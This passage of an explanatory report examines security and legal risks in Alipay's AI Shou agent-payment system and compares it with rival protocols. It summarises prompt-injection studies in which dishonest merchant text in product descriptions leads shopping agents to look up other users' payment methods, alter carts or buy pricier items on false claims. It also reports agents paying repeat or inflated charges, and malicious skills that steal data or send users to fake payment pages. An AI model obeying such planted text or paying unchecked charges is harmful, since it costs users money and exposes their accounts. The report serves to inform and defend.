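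These rules protect the user's computer and help keep the user away from fake payment pages, but none of them would stop an ordinary sentence that contains a lie. In the skill, they are also written as instructions to the model, which is the part of the system that prompt injection targets. Alipay may also enforce them inside the payment tool, but the skill doesn't show whether it does.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how well such sentences work. They used sample shopping agents for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user confirms a cart and the parties sign the order cryptographically. The researchers added a dishonest merchant's text to product descriptions, then ran the agents on the small Gemini models associated with the samples:

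| What the merchant's text did | Trials | Attacks that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment method | 50 | 90% |
| Told the agent to alter the cart | 50 | 56% |
| Made a false claim, such as that the cheaper product was discontinued | 90 | 73% |

The false claim is the hardest to defend against because it contains no instruction that the model could refuse. The agent relies on the claim and picks the more expensive product. Every signature on the order is valid, and the price matches the listing. In another test with different agent software, the claim changed the agent's choice in all 30 trials, while agents that saw the same products without the claim never switched.

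The false claim's success rate varied widely by model. It was 23% to 73% across the 17 Google models tested, 41% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and about 1% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The rates for the first two attacks also depended on how hard the researchers tried. They rewrote the wording over three rounds, and the first attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%. A merchant who made a single careless attempt would probably succeed less often.

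Only some of these attacks would work on Alipay. The commands in Alipay's buyer skill don't let an agent name another user's account, so the first attack has no obvious equivalent. A seller that raised its price would have to put the new price on the bill, where the user could see it. But the false claim would work in much the same way. An agent comparing two industry reports could read a false claim that the cheaper one is out of date and order the other. The bill would be genuine, and the summary wouldn't mention the report the agent rejected.

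Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm whenever an agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, unless the user has set a budget. In their tests, this rule caught all 68 misleading orders they checked, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no budget set. The researchers warn that the rule works only if users read the prompt instead of approving it automatically. Alipay's payment step also depends on the user's attention, but it doesn't show the cheaper alternative.

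### Sellers who overcharge

A dishonest merchant can still issue a bill with a valid signature. The user sees the merchant's name before paying, but that doesn't help much if they have never heard of the merchant.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how agents deal with sellers who overcharge. Each of 12 models had 80 tasks that involved buying financial data on a small budget and submitting an expense report. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid in real digital currency through the rival protocol x402.

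Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. In 110 of those, the main fault was that the agent paid twice for the same thing or paid more than the listed price. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

The best models were very reliable. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon failed only one task each out of 80, with no payment or budget errors. The results for Chinese models probably matter more for Alipay's customers, and these were worse:

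| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 24% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61% | 35% |

The test did not include Alibaba's Qwen. Chen and colleagues ran each model only once per task, and they work for BlockRun, which operates the service that connected the agents to the models. Their scoring is also strict. In one task, Sonnet failed because it paid $0.001 a second time for a data sheet. Opus passed by buying the sheet from another seller for $0.010, although its run cost the client more than Sonnet's.

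A dishonest server could easily try the repeat charge on an A2M buyer. It could take the payment and then return another 402 code, and Alipay tells the agent to treat every 402 as a new purchase. In the April version, the user would see a second bill for the same report and could refuse to pay. With a spending allowance, the charge might go through unnoticed. Chen and colleagues recommend checking past receipts and listed prices before each payment, but Alipay's skill has no step for either check.

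An agent can also be good at its job overall and still get cheated often. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, with five runs per model. About a quarter of the suppliers became fraudulent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by far, turning 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million on average, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at avoiding fraud but in the middle on profit.

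Fan and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, tested shopkeepers who haggle over bulk stock, so their fraud rankings may not apply to an agent buying single searches. But the gap they found between profit and caution is a useful warning, because a user who is happy with an agent's finished research might never find out that a tenth of the purchases behind it were worthless.

### Fake skills

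Installing a malicious skill can also expose a user to fraud before any bill exists. An agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access it already has to files and programs, so the skill can steal data without selling anything.

Estimates of how common these skills are vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or about one in 630. One group, which imitated known brands, was behind 54% of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed the same 157 and counted only 95 as malicious, because it required evidence that the maker meant to harm the user.

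Alipay's skill is listed on ClawHub, a registry that contained many malicious skills early in the year. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%.

Alipay is an obvious brand to imitate, and a fake version of its skill could leave out the real one's safeguards on web addresses and inputs. The user would still have one strong protection, because a payment from the bound wallet needs an identity check in the Alipay app. A fake skill could try to get around this check by sending the user to a fake payment page. Users can largely avoid this by installing the skill from a source Alipay links to and entering payment details only in the app.

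### Tampered payment software

The skill is only text. The agent communicates with Alipay through alipay-bot, a command-line tool it downloads from npm, a public library of software packages. If an attacker replaced that package, every agent that installed the replacement would run the attacker's code.

Alipay has two defences against this. The skill specifies an exact version, 1.0.0, so a malicious update wouldn't reach users automatically. It also includes the package's SHA-512 fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the package would change the fingerprint, and the agent must refuse to install a package whose fingerprint doesn't match.

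The check has limits:

- The agent runs it only when installing the tool. If a program called alipay-bot is already on the computer, the agent skips the installation and uses that program.
- A matching fingerprint confirms that the package is the one Alipay intended, but the package could still contain mistakes. Fixing the version also delays repairs, because users keep the old tool until Alipay updates the skill.
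- The expected fingerprint is in the skill file, so a fake skill could name a different package and supply a fingerprint that matches it.

The command in the guide to Alipay's repository, which installs the newest version instead, also gives up the protection of a fixed version.

If someone tampered with the tool, the payment step in the app would again be the main protection. The tool could show one price in the chat and send the user a link to a different bill. The app gets its details from Alipay, so it should show the real amount and merchant, which makes it safer to check the order there than in the chat. The five-minute limit on payment links protects only against someone reusing an old link.

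### Paid for but not delivered

If the seller's response is empty, the agent stops, reports the trade number and sends Alipay no receipt. This is sensible, but the test for delivery is very weak because the agent checks only whether the response contains anything. A seller could return one useless paragraph, and the agent would show it to the user and send the receipt.

The agent might also send the receipt after getting an error page. The payment tool returns the seller's status code along with the content, but Alipay doesn't tell the agent to check that code first.

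The skill has no refund command, so the buyer's obvious next step is to report the problem to Alipay, but the report form is poorly suited to complaints about a seller. It lists payment, status check and receipt as the stages where a problem can occur, with no option for a bad product and no field for the trade number. A user who wants money back can ask the agent to include the trade number in the description, though the skill doesn't guarantee a refund or even a reply.

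Alipay documents ways to dispute a payment in its international service. *Chargeback* lists reasons a payer can ask for a reversal, including goods that never arrived, defective goods and repeated charges. *Refund escalation* gives the merchant ten days to accept or refuse a refund request, and another five to start the refund if it accepts. Both pages are for merchants who use Ant International, and neither mentions AI Shou. Alipay doesn't appear to have published an equivalent for agent purchases in mainland China.

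A buyer with a complaint would also need evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the agent may hold the only record of the terms it saw when it decided to buy. Alipay's receipt is little help, because it doesn't describe the purchase. For a sizeable purchase, the buyer would be wise to save the chat and the seller's description.

Almost nobody will bother to complain about a 0.02 yuan report. That makes small purchases attractive to a dishonest seller, who could collect 2,000 yuan by cheating 100,000 people and perhaps never receive a complaint. Alipay is more likely than any buyer to notice, because a seller with many payments and few receipts would stand out. Alipay doesn't mention in the skill whether it checks for this pattern, and that check wouldn't catch a seller who sends every buyer a useless paragraph.

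Other systems built on HTTP 402 have the same weakness. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports that some attacks on x402 left buyers without the service they had paid for, while others let buyers get a service for free. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains that x402 does not place a hold on the buyer's money that would expire if the seller failed to deliver, so any refund has to be a separate payment. Alipay keeps accounts for both buyer and seller, so it should be able to return money more easily if it decides to.

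### Why the scanners disagree

Several companies have run automated security reviews of Alipay's buyer skill, and their verdicts range from safe to high risk. The skill appears in two listings on the registry skills.sh, and Snyk and Gen Agent Trust Hub reviewed both:

| Reviewer | Date in 2026 | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | 20 April | Benign, with medium confidence | The skill does what it claims to do |
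| Snyk, first listing | 27 April | High risk | The model handles payment links and other sensitive data |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub, first listing | 27 April | Safe | The software has a fixed version and a fingerprint |
| Snyk, second listing | 1 May | Medium risk | The skill reads outside text, downloads code and can move money |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub, second listing | 1 May | Safe | As for the first listing |
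| agentskill.sh | 7 June | 68 out of 100 | One "critical" finding and seven minor ones |

Snyk's two ratings differ because of one finding. In April, Snyk warned that the model has to repeat payment links, payment proofs and other signed data, which could leak. The warning is right about the links, although they expire quickly and each works for only one user. It seems to be wrong about the proofs, which the payment tool sends to the seller without showing them to the model. In May, Snyk left this finding out and kept the other three. The two listings may have contained slightly different text, or the scanner may have judged similar text differently. Outsiders can't easily check, because Snyk's scanner is a closed service.

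Snyk and Gen mostly agree on the facts, and both noticed that the skill downloads and runs a program. Snyk counts this as a risk because outside code then controls what the agent does, while Gen gives Alipay credit for the fixed version and the fingerprint. Snyk also marks the skill down for having direct access to money, which any payment skill would have. Snyk's rating seems closer to measuring how much harm a skill could do if something went wrong, and Gen's to measuring whether the maker took sensible precautions.

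ClawHub used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to assess the skill. The verdict was "benign", but it came with the more useful advice not to install the skill unless users could verify the publisher and the fingerprint.

The agentskill.sh score of 68 is almost meaningless. The "critical" finding is a false alarm. The flagged line tells the agent to stop and warn the user if the payment tool's output contains suspicious code, such as "eval", a command that runs code. The scanner evidently matched that word alone. The seven minor findings are all web addresses, including two placeholders made of x's and the rule that requires a secure "https://" address.

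### What a scan can show

Mistakes like these are common. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, 886 of them malicious. The best combination, the skill-vetter scanner running on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner, which is separate from the language model review above, never blocked a harmless skill but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The researchers didn't test Snyk's and Gen's scanners because they couldn't study how they work.

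The largest group of false alarms, 36%, involved access to passwords, keys or other local data. One scanner blocked a skill for a phone-call service because the skill sent an access key back to the company that had issued it. Another 19% involved code that seemed open to attack. In nearly half of those cases, the scanner had analyzed the code incorrectly or flagged ordinary text, such as an example in the documentation, as a dangerous command.

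Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, which is roughly the rate in the survey of 98,380 skills. A scanner with skill-vetter's error rates would catch about 149 of them but also flag almost 6,300 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 43 would be right.

Scanners also often disagree, partly because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware in files, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub had judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and powers, flagged only 7% of those skills, but 75% of the ones ClawHub had judged merely suspicious. ClawHub's judgements were also automated, so these percentages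 don't measure the scanners' accuracy.

Two scanners that agree can both be wrong, and running more scanners doesn't necessarily improve the result. *After the Party* (2026) warns that low overlap between scanners is hard to interpret when they examine different features under different rules.

A scan's list of what a skill can do is much more informative than the grade at the top. Snyk found that Alipay's skill installs a program, accepts text from strangers and can start payments, all worth knowing before installing it.

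These reviews also cover only part of a purchase. They examine the skill's text at one point in time, but the downloaded tool and Alipay's servers handle much of the purchase. None of the three scanners in the ClawHub comparison could fully observe what a skill does when it runs. The reviews of Alipay's skill don't cover the sellers either, so a buyer can't use them to judge whether a 0.02 yuan report will be any good.

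## What rules apply in China, and who bears a loss?

When AI Shou launched in April 2026, China had no rules specifically for payments by AI agents. The payment industry adopted its first in August, in a convention that binds payment companies but isn't law. General payment and consumer law applied all along, and it makes fairly clear who bears some losses. The payment company usually has to replace the money if a thief steals it from a user's wallet. If an agent orders the wrong report and the user approves it, the user will probably bear the loss.

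### The rules that already applied

Alipay has held a payment licence since 2011. The State Council's *非银行支付机构监督管理条例* (2023), which took effect on 1 May 2024, requires any company other than a bank to have a licence before it moves money on electronic instructions from payers or payees. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, supervises licence holders. Licence holders must guard against money laundering, terrorist financing, telecoms fraud, illegal fundraising and gambling, whether a person or an agent prepares the order.

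A foreign payment company must set up a licensed institution in mainland China to serve users there. Alipay can't share its licence with agent makers, because the People's Bank of China's *非银行支付机构监督管理条例实施细则* (2024) forbids companies to sell, rent or lend their licences.

A one-person company that sells its own reports doesn't need a licence, since it is only a customer of a payment company. If it opened a shop for other developers' skills, collected the buyers' money and passed it on, it would start to look like a payment business. The owner would be wise to let Alipay pay each developer directly instead.

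Older rules for online payments, in force from July 2016, also seem to fit AI Shou. The Payment and Clearing Association's *《非银行支付机构网络支付业务管理办法》条款释义*, a commentary on those rules, gives four features of an online payment:

- A payment company moves the money.
- The instruction comes from a computer, phone or similar device.
- The instruction travels over a public network.
- The payer's device doesn't interact with a dedicated payment terminal belonging to the seller.

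A purchase through A2M has all four. The 2016 rules also limit a customer's payments from an account balance to 1,000 yuan a day if the payment company uses fewer than two kinds of identity check, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the company must promise to cover losses in full. This could matter for spending allowances, where the user passes a check once and the agent pays many times, because it isn't clear whether the first check would count for the later payments. The central bank has replaced the regulation behind these rules, so some details may have changed.

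The E-Commerce Law of 2019 is the most useful of the older rules for someone who has lost money. It has separate provisions for three problems:

- **Poor security:** a payment company that breaks national security requirements has to compensate users for the resulting losses.
- **A mistaken payment:** users have to check the amount and the payee before they send an instruction. If the instruction still goes wrong, the payment company has to correct it and cover the loss, unless it can prove that it didn't cause the mistake.
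- **An unauthorised payment:** the payment company bears the loss unless it can prove that the user was at fault. A user who notices such a payment has to report it promptly.

These provisions put much of the burden of proof on the payment company, which is good for users. But lawmakers wrote them for people who make payments themselves, and it isn't always obvious how they apply when an agent makes the payment.

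### Who wrote the August convention, and whom does it bind?

The Payment and Clearing Association's convention took effect on 24 August, the day it was published. It has eight chapters and 34 articles, and Caixin describes it as the first Chinese self-regulation document devoted to agent payments. An association official told Economic Daily that some members had already begun experimenting and had asked the association for common standards (*拧紧智能体支付应用“安全阀”*, 2026).

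The association is an industry body that works closely with the central bank. Its members elect its leaders, and in 2016 they chose the president of the Agricultural Bank of China as chair, according to the association's *中国支付清算协会召开第二届会员代表大会* (2016). The current chair, Ren Deqi, also chairs the Bank of Communications. The central bank guided the drafting of the convention, so members have good reason to take it seriously.

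The convention covers members that manage accounts, process transactions, accept payments for merchants, or route and clear payments made through agents. Alipay is a member, and AI Shou accepts payments for merchants, so the convention covers the seller's side as well as the buyer's. People's Daily's *如何给AI支付立规矩？* (2026) gives the definition of an agent payment as one in which the member uses AI to start and carry out payment instructions with the user's authorisation and according to what the user really wants.

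The last part of that definition is hard to meet, because Alipay can check whether a user has authorised 0.02 yuan for a report but can't easily tell whether it was the report the user wanted.

The convention doesn't directly bind a company that only makes agents, a volunteer who improves OpenClaw, or a seller such as Bocha. Under it, licensed institutions handle core payment work, such as accounts and settlement, and members should control the risks of working with outside developers. Alipay could do this through its contracts, for example by cutting off a seller that keeps sending empty reports.

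Self-regulation is also weaker than law. Under the State Council's regulation, the central bank can fine a payment company or take away its licence. Xinhua describes the convention as a "soft" form of governance, and press reports on it don't mention penalties. The association said in October that it would organise checks, under the central bank's guidance, on members' compliance.

A broken promise in the convention probably isn't enough for an ordinary buyer to win a lawsuit. The buyer would do better to rely on the E-Commerce Law, or on the agreement with Alipay if it includes the same promise. A court might still look at the convention to decide what a careful payment company should have done.

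### What do members have to do?

Most of the duties are broad, and Alipay has already shown something that fits many of them:

| Duty | What Alipay has shown |
| --- | --- |
| Explore ways to check an agent's identity (KYA) | APASS, announced in September |
| Define what an agent may do, and sign an agreement with the user that makes responsibilities clear | Wallet binding, and rules that users can set; no published terms for an agent's mistakes |
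| Check the user's identity and willingness to pay | An identity check for each payment in the April version |
| Grade risks and limit transactions | Spending allowances, but no published maximum |
| Accept and handle complaints | A form for reporting problems, but no refund command |
| Make it easy to turn off agent payments and look up information | A closing link, a switch in Alipay, and the AI Wallet |
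| Keep human service where necessary, and other ways to pay | Alipay's ordinary payment methods |

The agreement with the user is probably the most important of these, because it defines which payments are outside the agent's authority. Chinese banks already have forms for a simpler case, in which a customer lets a company take money at regular intervals.

China Construction Bank's *中国建设银行非银行支付机构代收业务客户授权协议* (2021) has spaces for the payee, the purpose, the payment dates or conditions, the length of the authorisation and the maximum amount, and it explains how to cancel. An agreement for a shopping agent could copy most of this form, but a user who wants an agent to find the cheapest industry report can't name the payee in advance. The other limits would therefore have to be tighter, perhaps 1 yuan per report and 10 yuan a month.

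The convention's competition rules also bar members from using exclusive deals, forced bundling or low-price subsidies to restrict users' choice. Alipay would fairly clearly breach these rules if it paid an agent's maker to exclude other wallets, but probably not if the agent accepted only Alipay because its maker hadn't yet added another wallet.

Subsidies are harder to judge. Alipay's fee waiver for individual developers seems to be allowed, because they can still accept other payment methods. A campaign like February's milk tea giveaway could be more questionable if the coupons worked only with one agent and one wallet. Alibaba ran that campaign but isn't a payment company, so any complaint under the convention would have to concern Alipay's part in it. The reports don't explain how large a subsidy can be before it restricts choice. Next year's Lunar New Year promotions may be the first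 serious test of how the convention applies to subsidies.

Members also have to avoid algorithmic discrimination and pushing users to spend too much. An agent that steered people towards the most expensive report could break the second rule, but proving it would require records of many users' orders, which Alipay has and a single buyer doesn't.

### When does Alipay have to file?

Before formally offering the public a service in which agents start payments by themselves, a member has to report it to the association. Yicai says this rule applies to autonomous payment under both preset and general conditions, the second and third stages of the association's scale. A member doesn't have to report an assisted payment service, because a person starts each payment.

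The April version of AI Shou therefore needed no filing, even after the convention took effect. Alipay would have to file for the new service before letting a user's agent spend 10 yuan a month on reports without asking the user, even if the reports and sellers stayed the same.

The member also has to test whether the service works, is technically secure and meets ethical standards. It needs human support, risk monitoring, an emergency plan and a way to roll back when things go wrong. Yicai doesn't explain whether rolling back includes returning money or only restoring an earlier version of the software.

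Filing isn't the same as getting approval, and Yicai mentions no waiting period or power for the association to refuse a service. A company might be able to run a small private trial without filing, because the duty to file applies before a formal public launch.

Alipay does not appear to have published a filing for any agent payment service, and the association does not appear to have published a list of them. Alipay may still have followed the rules, since a filing can be confidential and some services may not need one.

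Alipay announced Machine Pay and its automatic shopping features 18 days after the convention took effect, so the duty already applied to any of them that were open to the public and paid without a person's approval. Spending allowances and automatic pay-per-use charging were already available by June and July. It is unclear from the reports whether members have to file for services that were running before 24 August.

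### Who is responsible for a loss?

Under the convention, whoever provides the payment service is responsible for it. The payment company has the main responsibility for the security of users' accounts, transactions, money and information, even if another company made the agent.

However, the rule doesn't make Alipay responsible for everything an agent buys. An agent can buy a useless report even though Alipay protected the account, charged the right price and paid the right merchant. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong, as three cases from AI Shou's market show.

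#### A wrong purchase that the user confirmed

A user who wanted this year's report on electric buses, but approved a payment for last year's without noticing, has a weak claim against Alipay under the E-Commerce Law. The payment was not unauthorised, because the user agreed to the merchant and the amount. It was most likely not a mistaken payment either, because Alipay carried out the instruction correctly.

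The user might have a claim against the seller if the description of the report was misleading. If it was accurate, the seller has done nothing wrong. Consumers in China have seven days to return most goods bought online, without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover digital goods they have downloaded.

The last party that might bear the loss is the agent's maker. The convention binds only the association's members, so it doesn't require an outside developer to compensate anyone. If the agent is a company's product, its terms of service may well limit the company's liability. If the user runs a free copy of OpenClaw on a laptop, there may be nobody to complain to. The E-Commerce Law treats a contract made through an automatic system as binding on whoever uses the system, which suggests that the buyer can't escape the purchase by blaming the software.

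Confirmation therefore matters in law as well as in the software. A user who has stopped reading the requests after many approvals has still approved the payment, and Alipay has a record of it.

#### A purchase outside the user's authority

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to 80 yuan a month on coffee, and it buys headphones for 300 yuan. This can't happen in the April version without the user's own identity check, but it could happen with a spending allowance. The user has a strong claim, because the E-Commerce Law puts the loss from an unauthorised payment on the payment company, and the convention's rule on responsibility leads to the same result. Alipay could also have blocked the order, since software can easily compare the price with the limit.

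It is harder to decide who bears a loss when the agent stays under the spending limit but ignores a less exact condition. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, gave an example of a conditional purchase in September, according to 财经网's promotional article *AI 时代被低估的基础设施，不是算力，是支付* (2026). The user tells an agent to book and pay for a product only if it costs no more than 500 yuan, will arrive within two weeks and meets the user's requirements.

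Alipay could check the price and the promised delivery date before paying, though the seller might still deliver late. Whether the product meets the user's requirements is a matter of judgement. Suppose the user asked for "a quiet keyboard" and finds the keyboard noisy. If the agent exceeded its authority, the payment would be unauthorised and Alipay probably liable. If the agent only made a poor choice, the case would be more like the electric bus report, and the user would bear the loss. Neither the law nor the published accounts of the convention define the difference.

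What counts as the user's fault is also unclear. Alipay doesn't have to pay if it can prove that the user caused an unauthorised payment. Giving away a password would clearly count. Installing a fake skill or giving an agent vague instructions might count too, but a person who can't read code has little chance of recognising a fake skill.

Both sides would need a record of what happened. At a conference in July, Li Yilong of the payment company Sunrate argued that companies should keep the user's instruction, the limits of the authorisation, the agent's reasoning and the results of risk checks, so that they could reconstruct a payment like replaying a video (涂, 2026, *Agent支付时代加速到来！WAIC现场直击*). Such a record would settle the headphones case but not the keyboard case, where the two sides would still disagree about what "a quiet keyboard" meant. The payment company would also hold most of the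 evidence in a dispute about its own liability.

Insurance may not cover a loss caused by an agent's mistake. 众安在线's *网络支付账户资金损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), a policy that can cover Alipay accounts, insures against losses when criminals steal a user's password or security tools. It excludes money that the user chose to transfer, and its list of covered losses doesn't mention agents. If an authorised agent misreads an instruction, nobody has stolen anything, so the policy probably wouldn't pay.

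#### A report that never arrives

In the third case, the user pays 0.02 yuan for the right report and the seller's server returns nothing. The seller has broken the contract and owes the user the report or a refund.

Alipay moved the money correctly, so its responsibility for the payment doesn't automatically include a refund. But the convention requires it to accept complaints about agent payments, and it knows who the seller is. The reports on the convention include no deadline for answering a complaint and no requirement that Alipay refund the buyer first and recover the money from the seller later. Refunding first would make sense for tiny purchases, since investigating a 0.02 yuan purchase would cost Alipay far more than the refund.

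A dishonest seller faces a larger risk in theory. Under China's consumer protection law, a seller that defrauds a consumer owes three times the price as extra compensation, with a minimum of 500 yuan. A buyer cheated out of 0.02 yuan could claim 500 yuan, or 25,000 times the price. This applies only if the seller deceived the buyer, and a server crash isn't fraud. The law protects people who buy for their daily lives, so a one-person company buying market data for its work may not qualify.

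Few people will go to court over a missing search result, even to win 500 yuan. But a seller that cheats 100,000 buyers to make 2,000 yuan would be taking a foolish risk, because four successful claims at the 500-yuan minimum would cost it everything it made.

### The central bank and Ant on what comes next

Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, addressed these gaps at a payment industry forum, which 中金在线's *中国人民银行副行长陆磊出席第十五届中国支付清算论坛* (2026) dates to 27 August. Xinhua reports Lu as saying that the industry's rules and dispute procedures assume that a person makes the final decision, and that this assumption no longer holds when an agent starts or helps with a transaction. The keyboard case is difficult for this reason.

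Lu was also wary of letting agents decide. The results of large language models are somewhat random, and their reasoning is hard for outsiders to follow. Lu warned that blindly giving the models authority over payments would damage the trust that money transfers depend on. This warning fits the convention, under which members may explore autonomous payments carefully and file before offering them.

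Han Xinyi largely agreed about what was missing, judging by the open questions on identity, autonomy and liability that Caixin reported from the same forum. The convention makes some progress on identity and autonomy but less on liability, which matters most to someone who has lost money.

Ant's answer is partly technical. At the September event where Han described the 500 yuan purchase, Lin Zhengmao, Ant's director of AI payments, said the company wants a control layer between the agent and the payment system. The layer would turn what a user wants into an authorisation and keep each payment within it. This should prevent many losses, but a company still has to pay for the rest, and Lin's account doesn't cover that. Ant would also benefit from a rule that made users responsible for every order within the authorisation.

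Lu was also concerned that companies are building systems that don't work together. Card networks, payment companies and technology firms in China and abroad had released more than ten agent payment protocols in a year. Caixin reports that Lu considered some incompatibility normal at this stage but feared it would become a lasting barrier between companies. Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026) describes the central bank as urging the industry to agree on unified rules and standards. Lu wanted companies to help regulators build a common technical standard for agent payments.

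The central bank does not appear to have issued a standard or binding rules for agent payments since then. If it issues either, Alipay may have to change the A2M protocol, and sellers may have to update their servers. A common standard could also specify what a receipt must record, which would give a buyer who receives an empty report better evidence than a trade number.

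## How do other agent payment systems differ?

Outside China, the closest equivalent to AI Shou is x402, a protocol that also uses HTTP 402 to charge an agent for a single item. It moves digital dollars, and the agent's software can pay without waiting for a person. Inside China, WeChat Pay's new skills help developers build ordinary checkouts, and UnionPay's agent cards are for buyers, so neither does the same job. None of these systems appears to let a foreign agent pay a Chinese one-person company 0.02 yuan for a report.

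### WeChat Pay's skills

WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service and Alipay's main rival, released a set of skills for AI assistants in April 2026. According to People's Daily, a developer loads a skill into an AI assistant and says what they need, and the assistant helps connect the developer's app to WeChat Pay.

*微信支付基础支付接入skill*, by ClawHub user zhangpeng319, describes a WeChat Pay integration skill that covers payments in apps, web pages and mini-programs, as well as refunds, bills and merchant sign-up. The assistant can recommend a type of payment, supply sample code and help find faults, but the customer is still a person who pays in WeChat. A developer who wanted to charge agents 0.02 yuan per search would apparently have to design the bill and the delivery check separately. Alipay's closest equivalent is its payment integration skill for sellers.

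These skills carry a risk for the seller. ClawHub's *微信支付接入skill*, a review of another listing, warns that that listing's troubleshooting steps involve pasting live payment credentials into the chat, and recommends using test credentials instead.

WeChat also lets an AI assistant operate mini-programs, but since 3 July, according to WeChat's developer changelog, a mini-program can't request a payment from inside the functions that the AI calls directly. The developer has to put the request where the user can see it, on a mini-program page or in a visual component. The same update applied this restriction to choosing an address, scanning a code and making a phone call, which all need a person at the screen. A WeChat user who orders through the assistant is therefore in much the same position as a buyer using AI Shou in April.

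### UnionPay's agent cards

UnionPay, China's bank card network, announced "agent bank cards" with 15 banks in July. *中国银联联合15家商业银行推出智能体银行卡* (钟, 2026) describes the agent card as an extra service on an existing card. The user turns it on in the bank's app and sets a spending limit and the kinds of purchase allowed. The agent then makes small payments by itself, while the user confirms large ones and gets a notice of every transaction. In 钟's examples, the travel app 航旅纵横 books a hotel, and Didi orders and pays for a ride.

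This makes the agent card a rival to Alipay AI Pay, the buyer's side of Alipay's system. The card goes further than AI Pay did in April because the agent can make small payments on its own, but 钟 doesn't say what amount counts as small.

How many people can use the payment function is also unclear. People's Daily reports that Ping An Bank, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank and Bank of Communications had issued cards by late August, but the advertising mostly promotes perks. Sina's *交通银行人工智能主题银行卡正式上线* (2026) promotes Bank of Communications' AI-themed debit card by promising cardholders AI benefits. 金融界's *智启算力新生态｜江苏银行在江苏省内率先推出AI主题信用卡，携手银联共创AI金融新体验* (2026) says Bank of Jiangsu's planned credit card offers computing allowances, cheaper AI memberships and early access to UnionPay's new payment services. Bank of Jiangsu is probably still waiting for UnionPay to finish those services, since it advertises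 early access to them.

UnionPay's seller product is closer to AI Shou. In June its merchant acquiring company, UnionPay Merchant Services, launched an AI payment service that lets a customer ask a question, place an order and pay in one conversation (Sina, *银联商务推出AI支付 实现对话即交易*, 2026). It follows APOP, UnionPay's open framework for agent payments, which 金融界 says has more than 40 partners. A merchant could use the service to sell to people who order through an agent, but Sina doesn't describe charging a program for each call.

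The e-commerce company JD has proposed another way to limit an agent's spending. Its Agent Autonomous Payment Protocol, which China Daily dates to 11 June, has six levels of autonomy and sends all agent spending through separate subaccounts. The user can restrict each subaccount by amount, purpose, payee and expiry date. This design is sensible for cheap searches because the agent can't spend more than the subaccount holds.

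### How x402 works

The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced the x402 payment protocol in May 2025, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). An independent foundation now manages it. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the x402 Foundation's operational launch on 14 July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. None of them is a mainland Chinese payment company.

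Most x402 payments use USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep equal in value to the US dollar. Each transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, costs a small network fee called gas. A company called a facilitator usually checks the payment, sends it to the blockchain and pays the gas. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the facilitator doesn't hold the buyer's or seller's money.

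To sell the 0.02 yuan report through x402, the seller first needs a dollar price. In mid-April, the yuan traded at about 6.82 to the dollar (阳江日报, 2026). At that rate, the report costs $0.002933. USDC has six decimal places, according to the skill file *x402-payments*, so the bill is for 2,933 of its smallest units.

Coinbase's *How x402 Works* and *x402 Specification v2* together give the sequence:

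1. The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server returns a 402 code with a bill in a header called PAYMENT-REQUIRED. The bill gives the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to transfer 2,933 units to that address. The authorisation includes a start time, an end time and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice.
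4. The agent repeats the request and attaches the signed authorisation in a header called PAYMENT-SIGNATURE.
5. The server sends the authorisation to the facilitator, which checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the amount, the recipient and the time limit. It also simulates the transfer.
6. The server prepares the report. The facilitator then submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
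7. The server delivers the report with a reference to the transaction.

Like A2M, this uses one request to get the bill and a second to get the report, but nobody opens an app between the two.

### Where x402 departs from Alipay's flow

The agent's software can sign every payment itself. A person may fund the wallet and set limits, but *x402 Specification v2* leaves budgets to whoever builds the buyer's software. Coinbase offers optional caps on each payment and on total spending over a period, plus a list of approved payees, but only in one programming language, TypeScript. On the Chinese payment association's scale, a buyer who uses these controls is making payments under preset conditions.

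Coinbase aims to settle 95% of payments on Base, the blockchain it launched, within 0.9 seconds. At that speed, an agent could pay for 40 searches in less than a minute, whereas approving them in the April version of AI Shou would take about ten minutes.

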